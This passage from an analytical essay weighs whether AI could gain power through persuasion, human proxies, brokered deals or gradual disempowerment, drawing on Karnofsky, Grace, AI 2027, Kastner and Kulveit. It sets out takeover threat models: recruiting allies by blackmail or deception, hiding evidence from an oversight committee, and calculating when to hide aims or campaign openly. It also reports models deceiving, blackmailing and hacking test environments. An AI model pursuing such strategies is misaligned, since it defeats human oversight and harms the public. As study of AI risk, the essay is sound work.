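Forecasts for the next few years tend to be higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel prizewinner. His position makes him well informed about the subject but also gives him a stake in it.

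| Estimate | Hardware | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Enough for one future training run | About 300 million copies for a year |
| Karnofsky's method applied to Grok 4 | Enough for the largest known training run | About 160,000 copies for a year |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | What OpenAI used to run its models | About 7 million workers, on tasks AI could already do |
| AI 2027, forecast for late 2027 | 6% of one company's computing power | About 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |

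Two trends should increase the number of AI workers a company can run. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a company can afford many more AI workers of the same ability each year.

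Other users want the same chips, though. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. AIs that wanted chips for their own plans would have to either take them from paying customers, who might notice, or earn enough to outbid those customers. Outbidding them would be expensive, since Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

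By the newer figures, Karnofsky's number is too high for today's hardware, but his main point still holds. Seven million workers are more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and would far outnumber the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI laboratories, though they would still be a small fraction of the world's workforce. A headcount also measures how much work AIs could do, not how much power they would have, just as a million brilliant lawyers could win no cases without clients and the right to appear in court.

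### AI at work outside conversation

AI systems already do much more than talk. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding over to it. Three years earlier, AI could barely write a line of code. The AI-written code was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help.

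Lower costs give other companies a reason to follow. A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging a program. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for the same task, if it could do it.

Code matters to this dispute because it affects people whether or not they have read it. A change to a bank's loan-approval program affects every applicant without anyone having to persuade them. But people assigned AI its programming work and can take it away. The work is good evidence that AI can affect the world through computer systems, and much weaker evidence that an AI could use those systems for its own aims.

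The misbehaviour of some models is more relevant to that second point. Amodei writes that AI systems have deceived, blackmailed, schemed and cheated by hacking software environments, and reports that Anthropic's own models have shown misaligned behaviour during testing. Models also behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem that arises in training might not show up in tests or small-scale use.

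Nobody could have predicted any of this from an experiment on political opinions. Misbehaviour of this kind is still far from a takeover, because hacking a software environment is much easier than keeping control of a power grid while its owners try to take it back.

Amodei expects a more capable population of AIs to divide its work among software, cyber operations, research into physical technology, relationship building and statecraft. He thinks these AIs would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to, but he rejects the claim that theory alone shows they are likely to choose this. The AIs would have no bodies, but he points out that they could control existing robots or build new ones, and that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

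### Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubts that intelligence is such an overwhelming advantage. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a person of average ability in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what other people have discovered, built and organised over thousands of years. An AI that was merely cleverer than a person would likewise get most of its power from its role in society, and people might not give it a large one.

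She also looks for signs that clever people dominate, and finds few. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but gives them little power over others. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than the people they represent. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

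*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis on a related point about evolution. Bostrom attributed humanity's dominance to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had brought no such gain in power. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might be to us as we are to a mouse, but Davis asked what would follow if it were more as an elephant is to a mouse.

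Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Karnofsky's argument, in which AIs get their advantage from numbers. Grace says that an AI would need to work on the scale of a society to achieve what societies achieve. Hundreds of millions of cooperating copies would meet that condition, and a superintelligence would meet it by definition. Grace also guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating. Her Stone Age comparison is therefore more reassuring about the first AIs to surpass individual humans than about much stronger ones.

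Her point about an AI's place in society is harder to answer. A person's power depends on whether other people employ them, pay them, listen to them and recognise their rights. If AI systems can't own property and their earnings go to their owners, they may do a lot of valuable work and gain almost nothing from it. A superintelligence would then still change society mainly through goods, services and institutions, but people would decide what to do with the proceeds.

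Objectors can reply that owners are already giving AI systems access to code, stock trading and military drones, and that some models have cheated by hacking their software environments. Neither observation shows how far that access would extend. A bank could let an agent approve small payments without letting it run the bank, although some writers expect people to hand over decisions on that scale voluntarily.

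Grace also describes a world in which AIs pursue various aims and speak very persuasively, but have no property, votes or pay, and people treat them with suspicion. She sees a constant risk that they will talk people into giving them power, for instance by claiming to be an oppressed minority. The main safeguard is that everyone knows what the AIs want. The more a society kept an AI from controlling money and institutions, the more the AI would have to rely on conversation. If Grace is right about how people would treat AI systems, the objection is much weaker.

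Grace points out that large companies pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power, and can do far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. This example counts against Karnofsky's prediction of defeat, though companies are made of people who can refuse to cooperate. It gives more support to the objection's claim about channels. A large retailer spends heavily on advertising, but it probably changes a town more by opening a warehouse there and undercutting the local shops.

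### Whether intelligence can build or run a society

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks that people in the technology industry overrate intelligence in general. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he argues that a shortage of intelligence isn't the main limit on economic growth. Growth depends on making physical objects, which uses up land, water and energy. Designers also have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and he doesn't believe that any amount of intelligence could replace this with simulation. Software companies have grown quickly because they can skip most of that work, and he considers them a poor model for the rest of the economy.

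His main example comes from an engineer at an AI firm who suggested that AI would soon provide clean water to struggling cities in developing countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, and unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation. Business owners object to having their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In some places armed gangs buy water cheaply, resell it at extortionate prices, and will use violence against anyone who threatens the trade. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand all these problems but would have no way of overcoming them.

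This argument is strong when applied to a machine that can only produce plans, but weaker against one that has money or authority. A superintelligence with a large income could pay the workers to retire early, subsidise water bills for ten years and compensate the shops for lost trade. Rich governments and development banks do such things now, with mixed results, which suggests that money helps a good deal but often isn't enough. Money wouldn't remove the armed gangs, for example, and a minister who suspected the AI's motives might turn down a free water system.

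Fukuyama's obstacles also differ in kind from the ones Karnofsky's AIs face. Building a water system requires thousands of people to keep doing their jobs for years, whereas shutting one down might require control of only a few pumps. An agent could therefore have enough power to disable a city's services without being able to run them. Karnofsky may be right that AIs could overpower humanity, and Fukuyama may also be right that intelligence can't build a better society by itself. An AI that wanted a functioning society to serve its aims would need more than the power to defeat people, at least until robots could do their work.

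Every obstacle in the water example is also a person who doesn't want something to happen. An AI could pay them, threaten them, go around them or change their mind. Fukuyama's argument gives no reason to expect any one of these to work best, but it makes it hard to believe that an AI with money and technology would have no use for persuasion.

### Human allies in the takeover scenarios

Karnofsky excluded subtle manipulation from his definition of defeat, but in his scenario the AIs still get a lot of help from people. In an appendix, he describes them recruiting human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. The AIs' operating site would then legally belong to a person and be hard for the authorities to detect. The AIs might win these allies through manipulation or deception, blackmail or other threats, or sincere promises to treat them well once AI is in charge.

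Only some of these methods are the kind of persuasion that opinion experiments measure. Others are threats, such as blackmail, or offers, such as a promise of good treatment. Some helpers wouldn't need to be won over, because an AI could rent a server by posing as an ordinary customer, or sign a contract with someone happy to do business with it.

The AI would also need far fewer people than a political campaign does. Bostrom thought a single compliant helper would probably be enough for an AI to complete its secret preparations. An experiment that reports an average shift among thousands of volunteers is poor evidence about whether an AI could find such a helper, because the AI wouldn't have to persuade the average person. It could approach a great many people and ignore everyone who refused.

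There is good reason to expect that a superintelligence would have ways to influence society besides conversation, such as controlling resources and institutions, and that more of its influence could come through them. Persuasion would still matter, though. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs look for human allies while they still have little or no property, and what those few people decide affects whether the AIs ever get any.

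## The reply that persuasion is the cheapest lever and the first available

Some people reply to the channel-mismatch objection that they expect a capable AI to use persuasion first and to gain other forms of power through it. If the AI needs a few human allies before it has any money, talking is the obvious way to win them over. People who make this reply can accept that money, institutions and force would matter more in the end.

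### The three claims

The reply combines three claims:

1. Persuasion requires no property, body or legal standing.
2. An AI could persuade people well before it could get its way by other means.
3. Persuasion converts into money, allies and public office.

The claim about requirements is nearly true. An AI can't own a factory or stand guard at a gate, but any chatbot can talk. Talking requires computing power and someone willing to listen, and a chatbot already open to the public has both. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) identifies the computation needed to generate persuasive messages, in a brain or a machine, as a key factor in how hard persuasion is. A lawyer may spend a week looking for the argument that will win over a jury, and an AI has an obvious advantage in that kind of search.

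Persuasion can be risky even if it takes few resources. Whenever an AI with something to hide asks someone for help, that person can refuse and report the conversation. We would have to measure how many resources it takes to persuade each person in practice.

In October 2023, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). Two years later, The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said events had proved him right. The experiments against champion debaters support his prediction for short text conversations. But AI systems also became very good at programming over the same period, so persuasion may have been an early ability but not the first.

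The claim about conversion fits Russell's comparison of power to energy. The charity experiment Clark reported is a small real example, but getting someone to give up part of a £1 bonus is a long way from gaining control of a bank or a ministry. Most of the argument is about whether an AI could get from one to the other.

### Kokotajlo on persuasion tools

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2020 that powerful persuasion tools might arrive before AI with general human-level ability. He mainly meant tools that people would use on one another, such as chatbots, systems that choose what news people see, and software that analyses an audience and helps write propaganda for it. Another example was a "coach" that reads a conversation and tells its user what to say next. His more speculative examples included drugs that make people suggestible.

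Most of these tools already existed in weak form, and Kokotajlo saw no reason they couldn't improve gradually without general intelligence. A chatbot too clumsy to hold a conversation might still make a good coach. Language models had also made it easy to measure things like a reader's ideology, so developers could train systems to change them. Software can also learn from millions of conversations at once, whereas earlier propagandists had to rely on slow, unreliable signs of success.

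*My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about training. A company that trained a model on many real users, for instance to sell products on commission, would get much better results than any hobbyist. Simulated users would help less, because a model can learn to exploit quirks that real people don't have.

Kokotajlo thought that even small improvements could matter, such as a 10% increase in the rate at which a message spreads. Suppose 1,000 people read a slogan and each passes it to one new person. In the twentieth round, it still reaches 1,000 new readers. If each reader passes it to 1.1 new people on average, the twentieth round reaches about 6,700. Real messages eventually run out of new readers, but a slight advantage can compound for a long time first.

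He expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, leaving public debate somewhat worse but not ruined. He worried mainly that a society that argues badly is worse at noticing danger. People could lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover long before any takeover happened. If so, persuasion could decide the outcome even if the AI later used force to take over.

### Grace on spreading values openly

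Many forecasts describe AI systems that hide their aims until they are strong enough to take over. In the blog post *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Grace (2024) argues that this is often a poor plan for agents ranging from about as powerful as she is to almost powerful enough to conquer the world.

She imagines an AI that wants more red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could pretend to have normal tastes and bet on becoming all-powerful later. Or it could design a striped flag for a popular cause, invent a slang word, or, if it talks to billions of people a day, imply that elites like the look. People's surface tastes change all the time, in everything from moustaches to family size, so an eloquent and persistent agent has a good chance of changing them a little.

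Grace also doubts that total control is worth proportionally far more than partial control. Taking control of 1% of the world might be worth something like 1% of the future in expectation. A small faction might eventually lose everything, but if one faction is going to end up with everything, the small one has some chance of being that faction. She wasn't sure whether that chance would be above or below 1%, and said she hadn't thought the whole argument through at length.

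Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Let control of the whole future be worth 100%. An AI that keeps quiet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over and gets nothing if it fails. An AI that campaigns openly has an even chance of winning a lasting 1% share. If the AI values a share in proportion to its size, then

waiting is worth 0.001 × 100% = 0.1%, and

campaigning is worth 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%.

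Campaigning is worth five times as much as keeping quiet, but keeping quiet becomes the better choice when the chance of takeover rises above 0.5%. An AI that put its chance at 2% would therefore do better to keep quiet.

The flip point also depends on how the AI values a small share. A reader of *Partial value takeover without world takeover* suggested that much depends on how "grabby" its values are. An AI that is content with a good number of striped flags poses little threat, unlike one that wants everybody to spend all their time making them. The same even chance of a 1% share gives very different results for different AIs:

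| How the AI values a 1% share | Worth of the share | Worth of campaigning | Chance of takeover above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is easily satisfied (square root of the share) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| In proportion to its size | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| It wants nearly everything (square of the share) | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| It cares only about total control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that a rational AI will seek takeover only if it sees some realistic chance of success. One reader of the essay guessed that an AI would value its best peaceful alternative at close to zero, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. That would put the AI near the bottom of the table, where even a tiny chance of takeover is worth waiting for. Grace's campaigner doesn't rely on existing overlap, since it is trying to create some. But she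 limits her argument to cases where superficial changes in human values would be enough, and an AI might want something that no such change could provide.

An AI might also try both persuasion and takeover. Suppose one with a 2% chance of takeover campaigns openly, which alerts people and lowers that chance to 1.8%. If the campaign itself is worth about 0.5%, the two routes together are worth about 2.3%, more than the 2% from waiting. If the campaign halved the chance of takeover, they would be worth only about 1.5%. So whether doing both is better than waiting depends partly on how alarmed people would be by an AI that openly promoted its own values.

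Grace's argument supports the claim about timing, because systems inside her band will presumably exist before any system above it. It is much weaker as a forecast about a superintelligence, which might well have more than a 0.5% chance of taking over. Her argument also implies that AIs inside the band would campaign rather than hide, which people could observe more easily.

### Human proxies

An AI could concentrate on persuading a few people who have power or the ambition to get it, rather than the public. On this version of the reply, slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough. The AI would choose several ambitious people, help them with advice and introductions, and put more effort into those who made progress. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, and an AI with influence over such a ruler could get the same things built.

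The attraction of having many proxies is easy to calculate. If each of 100 proxies had a 1% chance of coming to power, and their fortunes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The proxies' fortunes would be linked, though. Two proxies in the same country would be rivals, and if one told a journalist that the AI had been writing their speeches, all of them could fall. The AI could also act as a trusted go-between for people who would never otherwise work together, such as an engineer and a publicist. This seems more plausible than creating a dictator, and even a small team could achieve a lot.

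The leaders of AI companies would be especially useful proxies. Their companies' models write code that runs in many places, so a leader could plant spyware almost anywhere. Their chat products also reach about a billion people. Proponents expect these leaders to be unusually easy to convince, because people who expect AI to turn out badly rarely run AI companies, and people tend to think well of what they have made. But these leaders also hear more warnings about deceptive AI than almost anyone, and they would still need engineers and security staff to carry out their orders.

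Proponents also point to people who have already fallen into delusions while talking with chatbots and damaged their own lives. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, Altman called the problem very small but not zero, and spoke of a few basis points of people close to losing touch with reality. A basis point is a hundredth of one percent, so three basis points of a billion users would be 300,000 people. That would be a large number of potential followers, but people in a mental health crisis are unlikely to be running a company or a government ministry.

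### Political skill in AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, shows how an AI might use persuasion to gain other kinds of power. In one of its two endings, a company called OpenBrain builds Agent-5, a superintelligence with aims of its own. By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still switch it off if it tried, so it works through the existing political system.

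Agent-5 knows what evidence would make OpenBrain's oversight committee stop the project, and makes sure none appears. It advises senior officials, who talk with it for hours a day. It also trades favours, for instance by telling one politician what another would want in return for support. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and promises better ones. The government sets up special economic zones where Agent-5 directs the construction of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2030 a successor AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The story begins with persuasion and ends with force, so it is compatible with both the objection and the reply.

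The scenario deliberately leaves out mind control. It treats as uncertain whether even a superintelligence could write text that would make a typical person betray their country. It also says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

That makes the scenario easier to believe, but it weakens the case for persuasion as the crucial skill. If an ordinary lobbyist's talent is enough, most of Agent-5's influence must have other causes. It gives better advice than anyone else, its users are afraid of losing to China, and the committee had already decided the project was probably safe.

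### Kastner's company chief

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), the AI uses its political skill on behalf of a person. The scenario was published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that the head of that company wants power. The group's members estimate a 2% to 20% chance that such a person would use AI to become a dictator, provided that the AIs themselves don't take over.

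The chief begins by secretly making the company's AIs loyal to him. When the government sets up an oversight committee, Agent-4 exaggerates the risks of seizing control to talk ambitious members out of it. Its successor, Agent-5, writes the chief's speeches, advises him on his appearance and tells him what to post online. It helps his rivals too, but less well, and sabotages them at important moments. It also adjusts social media so that people see more favourable stories about the chief. After an ally wins the 2028 presidential election, the chief becomes a special adviser and gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to himself, until he is making the president's decisions.

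An earlier draft had a military coup instead, but Kastner dropped it because an AI that could control robots well enough to defeat the army could probably manage something less heavy-handed. This is a strong form of the reply, in which even an agent that could win by force might prefer persuasion because it provokes less resistance.

One reader of Kastner's scenario doubted that subtle nudges could make such a difference. He guessed that they could raise the odds of the chief becoming dictator at most about tenfold. He compared the AI with TikTok, which he thought could never have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power, and he expected the losers to notice any large shift.

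The effect of a tenfold increase in someone's odds of ruling a country depends heavily on where they start. A 1 in 1,000 chance would rise to about 1 in 100, while a 1 in 10 chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would rise to odds of 10 to 9, or about 53%. Kastner's answer relies partly on this difference, because his chief starts with power and prestige. He also thought that the political skill of the best humans might be enough if the AI knew what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. Another reader compared this to a million robots that could defeat an army together even if each was only an expert fighter.

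The sceptic came to think that an AI with the "wildly superhuman" political ability that AI 2027 gives Agent-5 would probably succeed. Researchers have plenty of evidence that messages can nudge large groups, but another reader saw no evidence that an AI could get a particular official to do a particular thing.

The scenario also gives little support to the claim that persuasion requires no property. The chief starts with the world's most powerful AI and the authority to switch off its monitoring. He gains its loyalty through secret technical work and a few orders to submissive employees. Persuasion takes him little effort mainly because he already owns so much.

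### Rivals and societies that adapt

A common criticism of the reply is that many people want power, so any easy way of getting it should already have attracted competitors. People also react when they see a stranger gaining influence. They become suspicious, form alliances and change the rules, whereas a computer with a security flaw remains vulnerable until someone repairs it.

Proponents answer that this resistance has often failed. Revolutions are common, and much of Lenin's writing is advice on how to turn a stable society into an unstable one. AI could cause a crisis by itself, for example by putting many people out of work. These are good reasons not to count on stability. But unstable periods also give rivals opportunities, and most people who try to seize power in them fail.

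The rivals might have AI too. Kastner assumed a single leading company and accepted that a close race would make it harder for one group to act against government and civil society. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. If everyone can use equally persuasive AI, their efforts might largely cancel out, but Kokotajlo thought large and wealthy ideologies would get better tools and become stronger and more unified.

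AI could also help ordinary people resist persuasion. In *Import AI 451*, Clark (2026) describes a proposal to give everyone an automated delegate that monitors politics for them and suggests how to vote. Clark points out that politicians might then pay for campaigns to sway the delegates. Kokotajlo had described an extreme form of this attack, an input that makes an AI switch sides. An attacker who stole a copy of the delegate could privately test millions of messages on it until one worked, which nobody can do with a human voter. Delegates might therefore protect people from clever speeches but expose them to this kind of attack.

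### Influence without control

Another criticism is that influence isn't the same as rule. Technical advisers often exaggerate the dangers in their own field, and governments sometimes listen too much, but the advisers don't govern, because a minister can ignore them, ask someone else or dismiss them. AI developers might also limit what their systems say on the most sensitive subjects, including whether AI is safe.

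One answer is Kastner's company chief, who goes from adviser to ruler by choosing the other advisers. A more general answer is that an AI would need to deceive people on only a few important decisions, while the people it advises would have to stay alert all the time. But those deceptions would give the AI lasting control only if they left people unable to reverse course.

An AI could also shape society without ruling anything. In the interview with Cowen, Altman worried about models that "accidentally take over the world". If everybody talks to the same model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince people of something without any intent. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. His experience is relevant, but he teaches a few hundred students at a time, and an influence too weak to notice in a classroom could still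 matter across a billion users.

A harder problem is an AI that can persuade people but can't yet run an economy without them. Even if it talks a government into obeying it, it still needs people to repair its power lines and make its chips, so it has to keep them fed, paid and reasonably content. The result might be much like a company chief persuading people to live by his values. If all rulers depend on their followers, as some writers argue, persuasion would give the AI much more limited power than the word "takeover" suggests.

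The usual answer is that the AI would use its influence to end its dependence on people. It would convince them that they had solved the problem of making AI safe, encourage them to build robots that could run everything, and take over once it no longer needed them. AI 2027 follows roughly this course. The answer is coherent, but it means persuasion alone doesn't give the AI what it wants. People must also spend years building the robots, with many chances to become suspicious. An AI like the one in Grace's example wouldn't have this problem, because it could get its striped flags from people who had come to like them.

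### Persuasion or trade

The easiest way to persuade someone to do something may be to show them, truthfully, that it is in their interest. One version of the reply compares such a persuader to a market maker, a firm that buys shares from people who want to sell and resells them later to people who want to buy. The firm keeps the difference in price, and both customers get a trade they wanted. A persuader who knows what many people want could likewise find deals among them and take a share of the benefit.

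The main example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate, which Robert Caro described in *Master of the Senate*. The job of Democratic leader came with almost no formal power, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee places as tradable. He persuaded senators to swap places so that they got committees they valued more, and they knew that future favours depended on him. He also found out which senators needed campaign money and which needed help with a local project. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but still made deals with him.

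Such a broker is useful when no two people can make a swap that pleases both. For example, Senator A sits on the agriculture committee and wants foreign relations, B sits on foreign relations and wants finance, and C sits on finance and wants agriculture. All three get what they want if they rotate. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so a broker who can search all the combinations will find deals that the members would miss. An AI could do this for millions of people.

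By the earlier distinction, a persuader changes what people believe about their options, and a trader changes the options themselves. An AI that tells a family about a cheaper mortgage already on the market is persuading them. If it arranges a rotation of committee seats, it creates a new option and influences senators mostly through exchange, though it still has to persuade each of them that the others will keep their word. Critics of the Johnson example say he also badgered and threatened his colleagues. Its defenders answer that his harassment mainly showed senators which votes he cared about. But threatening to withhold favours still counts as a threat, even if he obtained those favours through trade.

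The classification matters because some writers use "superpersuasion" to cover bribery, blackmail and even drugs. An AI would almost certainly rely on persuasion under that definition, but only because the definition includes most of the channels that objectors have in mind. If persuasion means changing beliefs, Johnson's career supports the objection at least as well as it supports the reply.

Opinion experiments reveal little about this kind of influence, whatever it is called, because their chatbots have nothing to trade. Present-day models may not even work out what each listener wants. Moore, Overmark and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* that models can persuade people without planning around what those people think. Johnson's method depended on knowing what each senator wanted, an ability that the experiments have hardly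 tested in AI.

Honest deals could still give an AI a dangerous amount of power. Suppose a million people can each gain £1,000 by trading with it, but if they all do, its growing power will eventually cost each of them £2,000. One person's trade adds only a millionth of that power, which costs them a fifth of a penny. Each person therefore does better by accepting, whatever the others do, but if everyone accepts, each ends up £1,000 worse off. Competing AIs might offer better terms, and a trustworthy personal AI could help people compare them. But the AI that finds the best deals would also earn the most money and learn the most about its customers, so a small lead could grow into a large one.

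## The view that people would hand over decisions without a contest

In the trading example, a million people each accept a good offer and together give away more than they gain. Nobody threatens them or changes their politics. Some writers expect AI to shape society in much the same way. Firms, officials and ordinary people would let AI systems make more and more of their decisions because this was cheaper or faster, or led to better decisions. On this view, an AI could shape society without force or persuasion, and perhaps without seeking power.

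*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that plots against its owners. People could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if each system does what its user asks.

### Why institutions respond to people now

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also need people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. Kulveit and colleagues consider this need the more important reason, and think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it. If AI did the work, people's deliberate control would weaken too, since strikes only put pressure on employers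 who need the strikers' labor.

Employers pay wages because they need people's work. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy coffee because they have earned money, and farmers and baristas supply it because people can pay. If AI took over most work, less money would reach households, so firms would have less reason to make what households want. AI systems would also make more of the decisions about suppliers, investments and hiring.

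Managers would have good reasons to let this happen. A firm that insists on a person checking every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Training an accountant takes years, whereas a company can copy a trained model as often as its computers allow. Employers also have to follow minimum wage and safety rules when they hire people, but few equivalent rules when they use AI. And if students and firms expect machines to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, which makes the machines even more attractive.

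In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer, perhaps through an income from the state, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

This makes the theory hard to check early. According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that people who expected AI to displace humanity would have predicted far more joblessness by now, given what AI can do. His point is fair against forecasts of a quick collapse in employment, but Kulveit's model predicts good wages for a while. A better early sign would be the share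 of large corporate decisions that AI systems make, which Kulveit and his coauthors suggest measuring.

### Culture and the state

Culture depends on people in a different way, because a recipe, song or religion survives only if people take it up and pass it on. This limits the harm culture can do, since a belief that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed much of the culture, an idea could spread because it was easy for them to pass on.

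One small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for new models. Models from other companies could later reproduce the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss conversation mostly in their account of culture. People talk with AI friends, tutors, therapists and romantic partners, which offer a patience that is scarce among humans, and those exchanges influence how they think and write. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could test huge numbers of messages and find the ones that best exploit psychological weaknesses. Conversation hardly appears in their account of the economy, and only briefly in their account of the state, where politicians ask AI systems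 which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means. The economic argument would be just as strong without any persuasion, and so would most of the political one.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public schooling and wider voting rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. They compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can afford to pay off important groups and ignore everyone else. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive a change in who pays for them.

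AI could also staff the police and the army, which would remove people who might refuse an order. If it drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need an AI to tell them what their rights were. Elections could continue while affecting less and less of what the government did.

### How one failure spreads to the rest

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and public opinion can spread harm, even though we might expect the state to restrain the economy and public opinion to restrain the state. For decades tobacco companies used their money to influence both governments and popular attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same.

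Fixing one part of the problem can also move it to another. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can afford coffee again, but they now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If it then protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they read. Giving voters more direct power would help against a bad government, but it would also make the government more sensitive to AI-made culture's influence on voters.

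Competition makes it harder to opt out. A country that kept people in charge of its firms and ministries might become poorer and weaker than its neighbours, so Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI's influence would need international agreement. They admit nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Whether people could stay in charge by owning everything

A common reply is that people wouldn't need jobs if they owned the AI companies. They could live on the profits and tell the companies what to do. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier argument against this, based on the English landed aristocracy. The aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth and firm control of its politics, but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

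The aristocrats' wealth was in land, while most of the growth was in factories, canals and railways. They could have bought shares in the new businesses, but it was hard to tell which would succeed, and many founders expanded by reinvesting their own profits. A landlord also knew roughly what a farmer could get from a field and could set the rent to take most of it. He knew much less about what a mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner kept more of the gain.

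A little arithmetic shows how quickly ownership could slip away. Suppose people start out owning everything, and in each round of investment a fixed fraction of their share passes to AI systems. After *n* rounds people own

(1 − fraction lost per round)ⁿ

of the economy. If they lose 1% per round, their share falls below half after 69 rounds, and if they lose 10%, after seven. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter. The calculation assumes that nothing flows back, though, and a government that taxed AI-held wealth could halt the decline.

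People's share of wealth can shrink without making them poorer. If the economy grew a hundredfold while their share fell to a tenth of what it was, they would own ten times as much as before. Many aristocrats lived comfortably through their decline, and few people today regret that power passed to a wider public. Those who find this hopeful usually assume that the AIs gaining power would have interests that matter morally, as the aristocrats' tenants did.

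The comparison is weakest on who would receive the lost share. Industrialists could own mills and sue debtors, but AI systems have no such legal rights today, so wealth lost by ordinary shareholders would go first to other people, such as the founders of AI companies. The example works better as a warning about control. Shareholders already struggle to supervise the managers of a large bank, and they would find it much harder to supervise AI managers that worked faster than they could follow, in industries they didn't understand.

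### Whether people would let it happen

Societies don't usually accept an upheaval of this size quietly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out this resistance. He argues that the feedback in their scenario only makes the danger worse, so people passively watch their institutions drift away from them.

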